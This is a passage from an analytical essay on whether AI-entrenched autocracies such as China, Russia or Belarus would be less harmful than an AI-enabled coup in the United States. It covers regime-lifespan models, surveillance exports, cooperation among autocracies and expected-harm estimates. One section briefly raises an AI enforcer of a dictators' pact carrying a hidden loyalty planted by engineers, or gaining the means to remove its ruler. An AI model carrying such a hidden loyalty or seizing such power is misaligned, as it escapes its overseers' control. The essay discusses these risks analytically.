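These causes of collapse compete with one another, so removing one of them matters more when the others are already weak. A simple model makes this clear. Let a regime face a constant yearly risk i of collapse from within and a yearly risk e of collapse through outside force. Its expected life in years is then

1 / (i + e)

A median life of 14 years corresponds to a total risk of falling of about 5% a year. If outside force accounts for 5% of that risk, as it does among the dictators in Svolik's data, the yearly risk from inside (i) is 4.75% and the yearly risk from outside (e) is 0.25%. A world regime has no outsiders, so its e is zero.

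| | Expected life of a national regime | Expected life of a world regime |
|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 20 years | 21 years |
| AI removes 99% of the internal risk | about 340 years | about 2,100 years |
| The national regime also escapes 99% of the outside risk | 2,000 years | about 2,100 years |

The numbers are only illustrative, because real risks change over time and Svolik's share counts leaders, not regimes. The pattern doesn't depend on the exact values. Without AI, controlling the world barely extends a dictatorship's life, because insiders would overthrow most dictators anyway. If AI removes the threat from insiders, outside rivals become the main danger, and a regime without them lasts about six times as long as one with them. This advantage disappears if a national regime can also keep outside rivals from overthrowing it.

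The model may overestimate how long a world regime would last. Governing eight billion people in hundreds of cultures might raise the internal risk, and the ruling group could split into new rivals. On the other hand, some of the internal risk in the model comes from the example of freer countries, which world control would also remove.

Few national regimes could reach the last row. A regime would need a nuclear deterrent that held for centuries and the ability to build and check its own AI systems. China has both the weapons and the laboratories. North Korea has the weapons, but it would have to rely on AI systems from abroad or on ones far behind the frontier. Belarus has neither. If it automated its police with Chinese or American systems, the supplier could switch them off, so its ruler's hold on power would depend on the supplier.

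There is therefore a strong case that a world dictatorship would outlast one in a country like Belarus, but only a weak case that it would outlast one in China. A Chinese Communist Party that used AI to make its rule permanent behind a secure deterrent would last about as long as a junta that had conquered the world. But the party would rule about 1.4 billion people, and the rest of humanity could go on living under other governments.

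## Whether entrenched autocracies stay within their borders

People elsewhere could keep living under other governments only if an entrenched regime stayed within its borders, and Amodei doubts that China's would. In his January 2026 essay, he listed the actors he fears might use powerful AI to take or hold power, in order of severity: the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, non-democratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies.

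Amodei worries most about actors with the best access to AI, the most political power to begin with, or a record of repression, and China has all three. It is second to the United States in AI and more likely than any other country to overtake it. Its government already uses AI surveillance against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in the western region of Xinjiang. He thinks a totalitarian state run with AI may be the default outcome in China and in the autocracies that buy its surveillance technology.

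He wants democracies to arm themselves with AI because he sees no other way to resist autocracies. He still ranks democracies second on his list of risks because AI tools need very few operators, so a government could get around the safeguards that stop it from using its army and spies against its own citizens. He considers most other autocracies a "fundamentally different and lesser risk", since they have no companies that produce frontier models. The most repressive, such as North Korea, have no significant AI industry.

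Amodei's list ranks actors rather than outcomes, so it is compatible with the claim that a seizure of power in a frontier democracy would be worse, even though it seems to reverse that claim. His reasons also mix how bad the misuse would be with how likely it is, since a record of repression mainly shows that a government is willing to commit it. Someone could accept his whole list and still believe that a coup in Washington, if it happened, would be the worst single event.

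The list conflicts with the idea that entrenchment is a local problem. Amodei fears that once each generation of AI helps to build the next, whoever leads may be very hard to catch, and that the leader could be an authoritarian government. He also thinks the world could split into autocratic spheres, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, with several powers too strong to conquer one another and each able to repress its own people indefinitely. Every regime would then stay within its borders, but most people would still live under a dictatorship that nobody could remove.

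### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic described what Chinese success might look like. In the first of its two scenarios, the US has tightened its chip controls and stopped distillation, as Anthropic recommends, and China can't match the American models released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Chinese AI companies have few foreign customers outside a narrow group of autocracies.

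In the second scenario Washington does neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Chinese industry and government have adopted AI faster than their American counterparts. Huawei and Alibaba run cheap data centres in many poorer countries, which gives the Party influence over those economies. Chinese military hackers have also broken into critical infrastructure in the US and most other countries.

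In Anthropic's second scenario, China conquers no other country. Chinese companies overtake America in the introduction, but in the fuller description their models remain slightly behind. China extends its reach through hacking and through products that are cheap and good enough, neither of which requires the world's best AI. The gap between the two countries' models in late 2026 already resembles this scenario, but the gap in compute looks more like the first. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. A country that short of chips would have trouble filling data centres abroad, unless it could meet its needs at home with American chips that it bought, smuggled or rented.

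In both scenarios, the US remains a democracy. If a small group seized power in Washington in 2027, it would inherit the tight controls and the two-year lead, and the first scenario would be more dangerous than the second for everyone else.

Anthropic also has money at stake. Tighter controls would hurt its Chinese competitors, and the government support it seeks for exporting American AI would help it sell abroad. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the story of a race with China benefits the companies that tell it. The day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy* who then headed Scale AI, told him in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America must "win the AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen used the prospect of Chinese global dominance to argue against AI safety regulation. People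 with a commercial motive can still be right about China, but their warnings need support from independent evidence.

The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that national power is determined by how widely a country uses AI in its factories, ports, power grids and hospitals, and that China may already be years ahead there. If so, American laboratories are wrong about which contest matters, but China's reach is a bigger worry than a comparison of models would suggest.

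### Control without a coup

In his Forethought article, Davidson doubts that the US could outgrow the rest of the world without tighter central control, which a coup might provide. He adds that a China-led bloc could outgrow the rest of the world if China ended up leading in AI.

China's government would not need a coup to control its companies. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market debut of Ant Group, a huge payments company, two days before trading was due to start. In 2025 Beijing restricted exports of rare earths, metals that foreign manufacturers of motors and electronics depend on. But China would still need to take the lead in AI from the US, which also has most of the chips. A coup in the US could add control over companies to those advantages.

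Using AI to make the Party's rule permanent probably wouldn't give China that lead by itself. Surveillance of citizens may have helped Chinese companies improve facial recognition, but the US still leads in general-purpose models. Permanent rule would, however, let the Party wait decades for its rivals to make mistakes, unless one of them was already too far ahead for waiting to help.

Beijing's control is also less complete than it looks. Chinese laboratories have given away some of their best models, which spreads the technology, though Anthropic reports that they are starting to keep the strongest ones to themselves. Provincial and city governments support competing factories, often against the central government's wishes.

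### Factories that build factories

Control over an economy might matter most in an "industrial explosion", in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. In a rough research note, *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect this to start later and proceed more slowly than an intelligence explosion. A developer can run millions of copies of an AI system as soon as it finishes training one, but millions of robots would take years to build.

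At first, AI would direct human workers, who might wear cameras and microphones so that it could correct them as they worked. Davidson and Hadshar guess that individual workers would become about twice as productive, that better management would triple output, and that moving office workers into manual jobs would double it again. Together these changes would raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then replace the workers and begin to build more robots.

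The two explosions would happen at different times, so different countries could lead them. In Forethought's January 2026 episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss what might make this kind of growth easier for dictatorships than for democracies, and whether a dictatorship that was beaten to AGI could still come to dominate industry. They also discuss why twice a rival's output could amount to a 30-year technological lead, which would be enough for military dominance.

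A government that doesn't face elections has some possible advantages. It can take land for factories, make workers wear cameras, and hold down household consumption so that more output goes into machines. Over the past two centuries, autocracies have been more likely than democracies to build their economies around heavy industry. China invests roughly 40% of its output each year, compared with a little over 20% in the US.

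Suppose robots did all the work and growth depended only on investment, so that China's economy grew by 40% a year and America's by 20%. If China started with 20% of world output and the US with 25%, China would overtake the US in about a year and a half. After ten years, its economy would be 3.7 times as large as America's.

The calculation assumes that a dollar of investment achieves as much in China as in the US. Guo and Xu (2026) doubt this in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, arguing that China is caught in a vicious cycle of weak demand, excess capacity and falling prices, and so cannot lead an AI industrial revolution. This cycle is a serious obstacle for a country whose factories need customers, but it might matter less to a government that wanted robots for their own sake, since it could buy them itself and use them to build more.

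Highly concentrated power may also significantly harm economic growth, according to Christopher Blattman in UChicago Harris' *Personalist penalty*, while democracies and autocracies with working institutions may both support it. Xi Jinping moved China towards one-man rule when he removed the limit on presidential terms in 2018. A small group that seized power in Washington would start out close to one-man rule, so the risk to growth weakens the case for American dominance after a coup at least as much as the case for Chinese dominance.

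Past predictions of Chinese failure have been inaccurate. Chatham House's *China's 'smart authoritarianism' has upended ideas about autocracies' limitations* (2025) notes that twenty years ago few observers expected an authoritarian China to become a serious rival in technology. Asialink's *How China achieved innovation without freedom* agrees that such regimes can innovate, but argues that this does not make them better at it than democracies, which still have many of the leading firms and the universities that attract the world's brightest people.

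China's industrial strength is harder to dispute. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that China had 2,027,200 factory robots in operation in 2024 and the US 393,700. China also generated nearly a third of the world's electricity in 2023, more than twice as much as the US. If AI models spread within months while factories took years to build, this industrial advantage could matter more than the American lead in software. The November 2026 episode about space launches, listed in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter, also discusses whether a US lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth.

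### Selling surveillance

A regime can affect people abroad without dominating the world, for example by selling other governments the tools it uses on its own people. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) compiled a record of international sales of facial recognition and related technology between 2008 and 2021. They drew on the sources of an earlier Carnegie Endowment report and on the websites and press coverage of nearly 2,900 surveillance companies, and had people check each deal. They found 1,636 deals, in which 36 countries sold to 136. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the US with 215.

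The customers differ more than the totals do. The table shows the average number of deals per importing country among the world's 100 largest economies. The last row is calculated from the others.

| Deals per importing country | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From the US | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| China's share | 9% | 26% |

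Mature democracies buy more surveillance technology overall, largely because they are richer. To account for this, Beraja and colleagues compared each pair of countries' trade in surveillance AI with their trade in other advanced goods, such as robots. Weak democracies and autocracies still bought more surveillance AI than expected, especially from China. American exports showed no such bias, and neither did China's exports of other advanced technology.

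Weak democracies and autocracies were more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest. There was no sign of a rise beforehand, which suggests that the unrest prompted the purchases. The purchases also coincided with a wider decline in the buyers' political institutions. Elections did not deteriorate in mature democracies that bought the same technology.

This evidence doesn't show that the cameras caused the decline. A government frightened by protests might buy cameras, arrest journalists and postpone an election in the same year, and the arrests and postponement could cause most of the decline. Each deal also counts once in the data, whether it is for a national police network or a small pilot project. The evidence establishes only that autocrats want the technology and buy it when they feel threatened, though Anthropic may be right that Chinese exports have enabled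 autocrats abroad to stifle dissent more effectively.

The effect of exported surveillance technology depends heavily on the government that buys it, as two African cases show. In 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which the company denied. Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, had already been in office for 33 years, so foreign technology can't explain his hold on power. In Zambia, the opposition defeated the incumbent president in the 2021 election.

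Exported surveillance tools may matter more as they improve. Today's cameras still need police officers willing to act on what they record, but a future package might include systems that do the officers' work. China could profit from selling it even if Beijing did not care who governed the buyer. Repression at home may also improve the tools China sells. *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges* (Dizikes, 2023), which covers earlier work co-written by Martin Beraja, reports that China's use of facial recognition helps the regime suppress dissent and may also advance the technology. Entrenchment in China would therefore have some effect abroad even under a government that cared only about staying in power.

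### Exiles and foreign voters

Governments also pursue their critics abroad, a practice known as transnational repression. Freedom House counted 1,219 physical incidents between 2014 and 2024, including assassinations, abductions and unlawful deportations. Forty-eight governments carried them out in 103 countries. China was responsible for 272, or 22%. The count excludes online threats and pressure on relatives at home, which are probably far more common.

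Even small autocracies pursue their critics abroad. In May 2021 Belarus used a false bomb threat to divert an airliner flying from Athens to Vilnius, then arrested the opposition journalist Raman Pratasevich when it landed in Minsk. AI could make tracking emigrants much cheaper, so that a government could follow the messages and movements of all of them, not only the famous ones. But the victims are mainly the regime's own nationals, and frightening Belarusians in Lithuania gives Lukashenko no say in how Lithuania is governed.

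Influence operations target foreigners, but so far their effects have been hard to find. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) compared the survey answers of American Twitter users with the Russian propaganda in their feeds during the 2016 election. One per cent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and the researchers found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. Even so, in December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence reports of a coordinated TikTok campaign that officials linked to Russia. A pro-European candidate won the repeat election.

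Amodei expects AI to be much more persuasive than this, especially agents that have known their users for years. Whoever controlled a popular assistant could reach people in many countries at once, so this danger is greatest from countries whose AI products are popular abroad. The US is already one of these countries, and China could be one in Anthropic's second scenario.

### Conquest

Invasion is the clearest case of an autocracy leaving its borders, and Russia has done it with about 2% of world output and no AI company near the frontier. It seized Crimea in 2014, launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and held about a fifth of the country four years later. In the occupied areas it has imposed Russian passports, courts and school lessons on several million people. Its nuclear weapons helped keep NATO from sending troops to stop it.

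The war also shows the limits of an ordinary autocracy's reach. Russia expected to take Kyiv within days and failed. By Western estimates it has lost more than a million soldiers killed or wounded, and when it called up reservists in September 2022, several hundred thousand people left the country. Amodei credits drones with a large part in Ukraine's defence and expects them to be just as important in defending Taiwan.

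AI could remove some of these limits, which links entrenchment to expansion. A ruler with automated forces would not need to call up reservists or silence grieving families, and could use the same machines to patrol Moscow and fight in Ukraine. A regime that no longer feared its own people would have less reason to avoid a long and costly war, though its neighbours could automate their defences too.

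Dan Altman (2020) found that attempts to conquer whole countries have become rare since 1945, while seizures of small territories have continued. Iraq made one of the rare attempts when it annexed Kuwait in August 1990, and a US-led coalition reversed the annexation within seven months. American and European weapons have helped Ukraine avoid complete conquest. Most autocracies therefore stay within their borders partly because other countries stop them, and a coup in Washington could stop the strongest of those countries from doing so. Any invasions that resulted would be part of the coup's harm, even though other regimes would carry them out.

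Taiwan is where a regional war would affect the whole world, because a Chinese conquest would threaten TSMC's chip factories. China might not be able to run the factories without foreign machines, materials and engineers, but it could cut off everyone else's access to the chips they make. The most likely result is a smaller American lead in AI, which could let China catch up without getting any closer to ruling other continents.

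### What Beijing wants

Scholars disagree about whether China would use a lead in AI to spread its political system. Rush Doshi, who later worked on China policy in the Biden White House, argues in *The Long Game* (2021) that the Chinese Communist Party has a long-standing strategy to displace the United States, first in Asia and, since about 2016, globally. He compares Party documents with China's actions.

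In *What Does China Want?* (2025), Kang, Wong and Chan examined about 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches, tracking phrases that Western analysts often treat as signs of global ambition. They concluded that China is a status quo power concerned mainly with the stability of its own regime, and that its aims abroad are limited and have long been much the same.

The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss argues in *A World Safe for Autocracy?* (2019) that Beijing isn't trying to make other countries copy its system, but that its loans, technology and diplomatic support make it easier for autocrats to survive. Xi Jinping's statements can be quoted both for and against the claim that China promotes its system abroad. In October 2017 he told a Party congress that China offered "a new option" to other countries, but in December he assured foreign politicians that it would not "export"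 its model.

Elizabeth Economy of the Hoover Institution thinks China is already exporting its political model. She points to its training of foreign officials, which includes how to control information online. The Chinese Communist Party also helped pay for a leadership school in Tanzania, which opened in 2022 and trains members of six southern African parties that have governed their countries since liberation. But helping to fund a school falls far short of controlling those parties, and they had stayed in power for decades before it opened.

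The evidence about present aims best supports Weiss's view. China has helped friendly rulers, and it wants Taiwan and most of the South China Sea, but it has not overthrown distant democracies to install governments like its own. This record is weaker reassurance than it seems, because China has never had a large lead in AI over everyone else, and a country's aims can grow when they become easier to achieve. A ruler who feared for the regime's survival might also want to control other countries because their freedom could inspire opposition at home.

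The aims of someone who seized power in the United States are also uncertain, because a hypothetical junta has no speeches to study. But anyone who had done so would have shown that they were willing to take great risks for power, whereas China's leaders inherited their power and much of their foreign policy has been cautious. This gives some support to the view that a US coup would be worse than Chinese leadership in AI, even if the two regimes had equal means. That is a judgement about character, however, and Xi's successors might be bolder than he is.

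### Where "national in scope" holds

How far an entrenched regime could reach depends mostly on what it already controls.

| Regime | Resources for AI | Likely reach if entrenched |
|---|---|---|
| Belarus, Cuba | Little of their own | Mostly their own citizens, including exiles |
| Gulf monarchies | Large data centres, with foreign chips and mostly foreign models | National, with some regional influence |
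| Russia | No frontier laboratory, but a large nuclear arsenal | Neighbouring countries, if nobody stops it |
| China | Laboratories near the frontier and the largest industrial base | Worldwide influence now, and possibly dominance if it took the lead |

The Gulf monarchies are the main example of Amodei's third group. American companies are building some of the world's largest data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a government there could seize the buildings and run whatever models it found inside. Amodei notes that seizing the models wouldn't enable the government to improve them. If AI were advancing quickly, the models would soon be out of date, and the government would have lost its supplier of new chips.

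The description "national in scope" is accurate enough for most of the world's 92 autocracies when they are compared with a coup in the United States. It is wrong for Russia because some Ukrainians already live under Russian rule, although Russia has little prospect of ruling the world. It is true of China only while another country leads in AI and industry. If China took a lasting lead in both, an American coup would still differ because it would end the largest democracy at the AI frontier, and perhaps because of the character of the people who seized power.

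## Whether autocracies can protect one another

The second objection to treating entrenchment as the lesser harm is that autocracies could form a cartel to keep one another in power. With the possible exception of China, none of the world's 92 autocracies has much prospect of ruling the world alone. But if every dictator could count on others for money, weapons and soldiers, and opponents had no safe country left to flee to, people under dozens of national regimes might be as trapped as people under a single global one.

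According to *The Illiberal International* (2025), a *Foreign Affairs* essay by Cheeseman, Bianchi and Cyr reposted on QOSHE, governments on the authoritarian spectrum rule more than 70% of the world's people. Their share of world output rose from 24% in 1992 to 46% in 2022, close to the half that Davidson thinks a bloc would need to outgrow everyone else. But the 46% is adjusted for local prices, which gives poorer countries' economies more weight, and it includes India. India produces about 7% of world output on this measure, and its soldiers fought Chinese troops on their shared border in 2020.

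### What they do for one another now

The closest cooperation is among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and it grew quickly after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. *The rise of authoritarian cooperation*, a 2026 paper from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes the support Russia received. Iran gave Russia the technology to build Iranian drones in Russian factories. North Korea sent missiles, other munitions and then troops, about 15,000 by April 2025 according to South Korean intelligence. China avoided sending weapons directly but supplied parts that Russian arms makers needed. Military exercises involving at least two of the four countries also became more frequent, rising from about three a year between 2003 and 2021 (61 in total) to around ten a year from 2022 to 2025 (35 in total).

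The help has also spread beyond Ukraine. When Israel and the United States bombed Iran for 12 days in June 2025, Iran's partners did little except condemn the attacks (Richard Fontaine and Andrea Kendall-Taylor, excerpted in OODA Loop's *The Axis of Upheaval Senses Its Moment*). The US and Israel attacked again in February 2026, in a war that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Russia and China again stayed out of the fighting, but this time they gave practical help. *How America's Adversaries Have Stopped Fighting Alone* (Tabatabai and Drennan, 2026) cites reports that Russia supplied targeting details for attacks on American forces and that Iran's Shahed drones carried Russian upgrades.

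On 17 July an Iranian missile killed three American soldiers at an air base in Jordan. Kendall-Taylor and Fontaine write that Iran had obtained detailed satellite images of the base from Chinese organisations (abridged Russian translation: ИноСМИ, *"Ось потрясений" вступает в бой. США растеряли свое главное преимущество*, 2026). The Lowy Institute judges that the wars in Ukraine and Iran would have gone very differently without such support. This is more plausible for Russia, which has needed parts and munitions for four years, than for Iran, which built most of its own missiles and drones.

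Sanctions also hurt less when other governments ignore them. Chinese oil purchases give Iran and Russia essential income, according to *Iran, China, Russia, and North Korea Are Joining Forces*, by the American advocacy group JINSA. Russia gets around trade restrictions through the Eurasian Economic Union, whose other members are Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Armenia. China has run its own international payment system since 2015, so banks have an alternative to the Western network.

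At the United Nations, Russia and China use their vetoes to shield clients such as Myanmar and, until 2024, Assad's Syria. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, which was by then supplying the Russian army. Smaller states' votes also matter in the Human Rights Council, which decides by majority. In October 2022 it voted 19 to 17 against debating a UN report on abuses in Xinjiang. Several of the 19 were democracies, including Namibia, so solidarity among dictators can't explain the whole vote. Chinese loans and trade probably also influenced it.

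Some of the cooperation targets critics. Egyptian police rounded up Uyghur students in 2017 and deported some to China. Russia and China train editors and producers from other countries in Moscow and Beijing. Rulers also copy one another without any agreement. Nicaragua, Kyrgyzstan and Georgia imitated Russia's 2012 law on "foreign agents", which stigmatises groups that receive money from abroad.

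Friendly governments also send observers to endorse rigged elections, as they did in Russia in 2024. This fits what Cooley and Dukalskis call "authoritarian snapback" in *Dictating the Agenda* (2025). Regimes that once tried only to keep liberal ideas out now promote illiberal ideas abroad, using tools that democracies invented, such as election monitoring.

The non-profit Action for Democracy has tried to count cases of coordination between autocracies, including meetings and media partnerships, and found more than 45,000 in 2024. The count measures how much contact there is, but it can't show that any regime lasted longer because of it.

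### Who gets rescued

Autocracies' ability to protect one another is tested most when a ruler is about to fall. During the mass protests against Alexander Lukashenko in Belarus in August 2020, Vladimir Putin announced that he had formed a police reserve to send if the situation got out of control, and the next month he promised a $1.5 billion loan. The police never crossed the border. But if Singh is right that soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side, the announcement may have helped keep Lukashenko's officers loyal. Lukashenko returned the favour in February 2022 by letting Russian troops invade Ukraine from Belarus.

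A month before that invasion, protests over fuel prices in Kazakhstan turned into riots and a power struggle within the elite. President Tokayev asked for help from the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a Russian-led alliance. It sent about 2,500 troops, most of them Russian, who left within two weeks with Tokayev still in office. The Lowy Institute says the alliance has no meaningful joint capability, and this mission needed little, since it involved guarding a few buildings. Tokayev showed Russia little loyalty in return. In June 2022 he sat beside Putin at a conference in St Petersburg and refused to recognise the breakaway regions that Russia was backing in Ukraine.

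Syria shows how much protection can achieve and how suddenly it can stop. After the uprising of 2011, Iran sent Bashar al-Assad equipment and military help, and Russia began bombing his opponents in 2015. He stayed in power for 13 years after the protests began. Then rebels took Aleppo at the end of November 2024, and on 8 December Assad fled to Moscow. Russia's forces were busy in Ukraine, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that had fought for him. Less than a year later, Putin received Syria's new president at the Kremlin, because Russia wanted to keep its bases on the Syrian coast.

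Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro lost power in January 2026, when American forces seized him. Russia had sold him sophisticated air defences, but they were out of order that day. The Lowy Institute cites the sale to argue that a lack of authoritarian support was not to blame for his fall. The sale is weak evidence of support, however, because a patron that intended to keep Maduro in power could have maintained the equipment.

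Research on relationships between autocracies mostly explains them by self-interest. Christian von Soest (2015), in *Democracy prevention*, argues that authoritarian powers choose which regimes to support, and prefer obedient ones, to improve their own chances of survival rather than out of ideological commitment to an "authoritarian international". IFES's *Understanding And Interrupting Authoritarian Collaboration*, by the political scientist Christina Cottiero, adds that they usually intervene militarily for regimes with which they have deep economic, social and security ties, or whose fall would destabilise the region. Anne Applebaum, in *Autocracy, Inc.* (2024), compares modern autocracies to a group of companies. She argues that they share no ideology but help one another because their rulers all want to keep their money and power.

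Lucan Way doubts that pressure from autocracies has achieved much. Way (2015), in *The limits of autocracy promotion*, found little evidence that Russian intervention had made other post-Soviet countries less democratic than they would have been anyway. Way (2016), in *The Authoritarian Threat*, argued that authoritarian powers care more about narrow national interests than about spreading their form of government. Their interventions can therefore have contradictory effects and sometimes increase pluralism, as when a power backs the opposition to an unfriendly government and so gives that country's voters more choice.

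Both articles predate the rescues in Belarus and Kazakhstan, and they mainly concern whether outsiders can make a country less democratic, which is harder than keeping an existing dictator in office. Svolik's figures suggest an upper limit on how much perfect protection would add. Uprisings, pressure to democratise and foreign intervention together removed 26% of the dictators he counted. If a cartel prevented all of these, and the same share applied to whole regimes, a regime with a 5% yearly risk of falling would have a 3.7% risk instead, and its expected life would rise from 20 years to 27. The main threat would still come from the ruler's own colleagues, and a foreign partner may not mind which of them wins.

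### What holds the group together

The four-country group is a poor model for a permanent cartel. Its leaders have never held a four-way summit. Foreign ministers from BRICS, which includes Iran, China and Russia, could not agree on a joint statement at their 2026 meeting because of differences over the Iran war. China shows no interest in supporting revolutionary movements abroad as the Soviet Union did. CNAS's *Forecasting the Future of the Axis of Upheaval* (2026) describes Moscow's view of the ties as "a flexible system of opportunistic cooperation".

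This flexibility may be a strength. Raufoglu's *Russia's 'Axis Of Upheaval' Is Built To Last Beyond Ukraine* reports Kendall-Taylor's view that judging the group as a traditional military alliance misses the bigger picture. A partner that sends satellite images risks much less than one that sends an army, so it can help more often. The improvement in support for Iran between 2025 and 2026 is evidence for this view, though it is only one case.

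Kendall-Taylor and Fontaine think the four countries cooperate mainly because they oppose American power, which can isolate them, punish them and perhaps bring down their governments. The Trump administration's friendlier approach to Russia, China and North Korea has not weakened the ties, and the attack on Iran and the capture of Maduro renewed their fear of American power. If a cartel succeeded so completely that no outside country could threaten its members, they would lose their strongest reason to cooperate, and each would have most to fear from the others.

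### Whether AI could make the promises binding

In a note to its profile of power concentration, 80,000 Hours suggests that AI might let states make permanently binding commitments. A state could then use threats to force other states to recognise its regime forever.

An ordinary threat fails if the target doubts that anyone would carry it out. Suppose a dictator built a system that would automatically attack the power grid of any country that stopped recognising his government, and that he couldn't switch off. If he could prove this to other governments, they would know that he couldn't back down. He might also demand that they install AI systems in their own ministries to prevent them and their successors from withdrawing recognition.

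The target could commit first to never giving in to such threats. But if both sides had made themselves unable to back down, the attack would go ahead and both would lose, so the race to commit first would be dangerous. Extortion would work best against countries that had neither nuclear weapons nor advanced AI, and many of them would probably submit to a much stronger state anyway.

Dictators who made a voluntary pact would need a way to enforce it. They could build an AI system together and put it in command of some of their forces, with orders to act against any member that broke the agreement. If it had enough power, such an institution might last as long as those that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe. But each member would have to trust that no other member's engineers had given the system a hidden loyalty. A ruler who let the system protect him from his own officers would also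 give it the means to remove him.

Without an enforcer, a pact lasts only while each member gains by keeping it. Take two similar regimes, each with a yearly chance p of needing rescue. A rescue is worth b to the ruler it saves and costs c to the one who sends help, and a ruler who refuses to help loses the other's protection for good. If rulers discount the future at a yearly rate r, sending help is worthwhile when

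c/b ≤ p / (p + r)

| Yearly chance of needing rescue (p) | Discount rate (r) | Highest cost worth paying, as a share of b |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 50% |
| 0.05% | 5% | 1% |
| 0.05% | 0.05% | 50% |

In the second row, AI removes 99% of the danger. Rulers who hardly expect to need help have little reason to rescue others, so AI weakens their pact by making each regime safer. The third row shows a possible exception. A ruler who expected AI to preserve his goals for centuries might care much more about distant dangers, and if his discount rate fell as far as his risk had, the pact would be as strong as before.

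The formula assumes equal partners, but most real partners are unequal. Assad could never have rescued Putin, so Russia must have had other reasons to help him. Partners' relative strength also changes over time. An agreement that froze the present order would appeal more to Russia, whose share of world output is small, than to China, which might expect to lead in AI. If China did take the lead, it would need a pact less, and Russia would have little to offer in return.

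### Rival autocratic spheres

In the autocratic spheres that Amodei fears, each power would be strong enough to deter the others, so their survival wouldn't depend on anyone keeping promises. In Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), three superstates fight a permanent war that none of them can win, and they change sides from time to time. The war uses up goods that might have made people comfortable and gives the rulers an excuse for repression, so the enemies help keep one another in power. The superstates also prevent their citizens from meeting foreigners, who might turn out to be much like them.

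Dictatorships have often tried harder to defeat each other than to protect each other. After Hitler and Stalin made their pact in August 1939, Soviet police handed over several hundred German and Austrian refugees to the Nazis, including some communists. Germany invaded the Soviet Union less than two years later. China and the Soviet Union, both communist, fought on their border in 1969, and China invaded communist Vietnam in 1979. Nuclear weapons make wars between great powers less likely, but they would not stop each power from trying to weaken the others by other means.

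A stable division of the world also requires the powers' AI systems to stay roughly equal. If AI progress accelerated itself as strongly as it does in the simulations where Sytsma assumes an intelligence explosion, one sphere would outgrow the rest, and the rival spheres would eventually give way to a single global regime.

### A cartel compared with a single regime

The objection has a weaker version, in which today's autocracies protect one another while democracies survive, and a stronger one, in which only autocracies remain.

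| | Autocracies alongside democracies | Only autocracies, in rival spheres | One global regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Free countries** | Some remain | None, unless a regime collapses | None |
| **Rivalry** | Between democracies and autocracies, and within each group | Among the spheres | None, unless the ruling group splits |
| **If one regime collapses** | Its dependants may fall too, and a democracy can help the successor | Its people may become free, or a rival may take over | Collapse affects the whole world |

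In the first column, exiles still have somewhere to go and regimes still face a freer neighbour's example. Democracies can also act against the autocracies directly. Amodei wants their intelligence services to use AI to weaken autocracies from the inside, and hopes that a coalition with the best AI could limit how those governments use it. None of this is possible in the second column, which would require the United States and the other large democracies all to fall. That could happen gradually, since *The Illiberal International* reports that 45 countries were moving towards autocracy in 2025 and that only 29 were still full democracies. But a seizure of power in Washington would immediately remove the strongest of them. The strong version of the cartel objection is therefore partly about what such a coup could lead to.

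Rivalry is the main difference between the second column and the third. *Why Orwell would hate AI* (80,000 Hours, 2024) lists war among the usual ends of totalitarian regimes. War could still topple a sphere, though not a global regime, but it could also kill huge numbers of people without freeing many of the survivors. The defeat of Nazi Germany in 1945 brought democracy to the places the Western Allies occupied, while most of those the Red Army occupied got another dictatorship. If every army belonged to an autocracy, a defeated regime would usually be replaced by another autocracy.

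Whether one collapse would spread depends on how much the regimes rely on one another. Eastern Europe's communist governments fell together in 1989 largely because they all depended on Soviet protection. A more varied group would be harder to bring down at once, and today's autocracies range from Iran's theocracy to China's one-party state. If one of them became free, its people might inspire others, but the remaining rulers would have a strong reason to intervene, as the Soviet Union did in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968.

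AI could make the regimes much more alike. If dozens of governments bought their police and administrative systems from one Chinese supplier, a single fault could disable all of them. Whoever controlled the supplier would also have power over every member of the cartel without conquering any of them.

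## Weighing severity against likelihood

A disaster that will probably never happen can matter less than a smaller one that is nearly certain. One way to allow for both size and likelihood is to calculate an expected harm for each outcome:

expected harm = P × N × T × B

P is the probability of the outcome, N is the number of people who would live under the regime, T is the number of years it would last, and B is how bad each of those years would be for each person. If B is 1, the result is in person-years of dictatorship.

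Only the harm that AI adds should count. If Lukashenko would have ruled Belarus until 2040 without AI, AI-enabled entrenchment does not make Belarusians worse off before then unless it also makes his rule harsher. Americans under an AI-enabled junta would be worse off from the first day.

### How many people already live under autocracy

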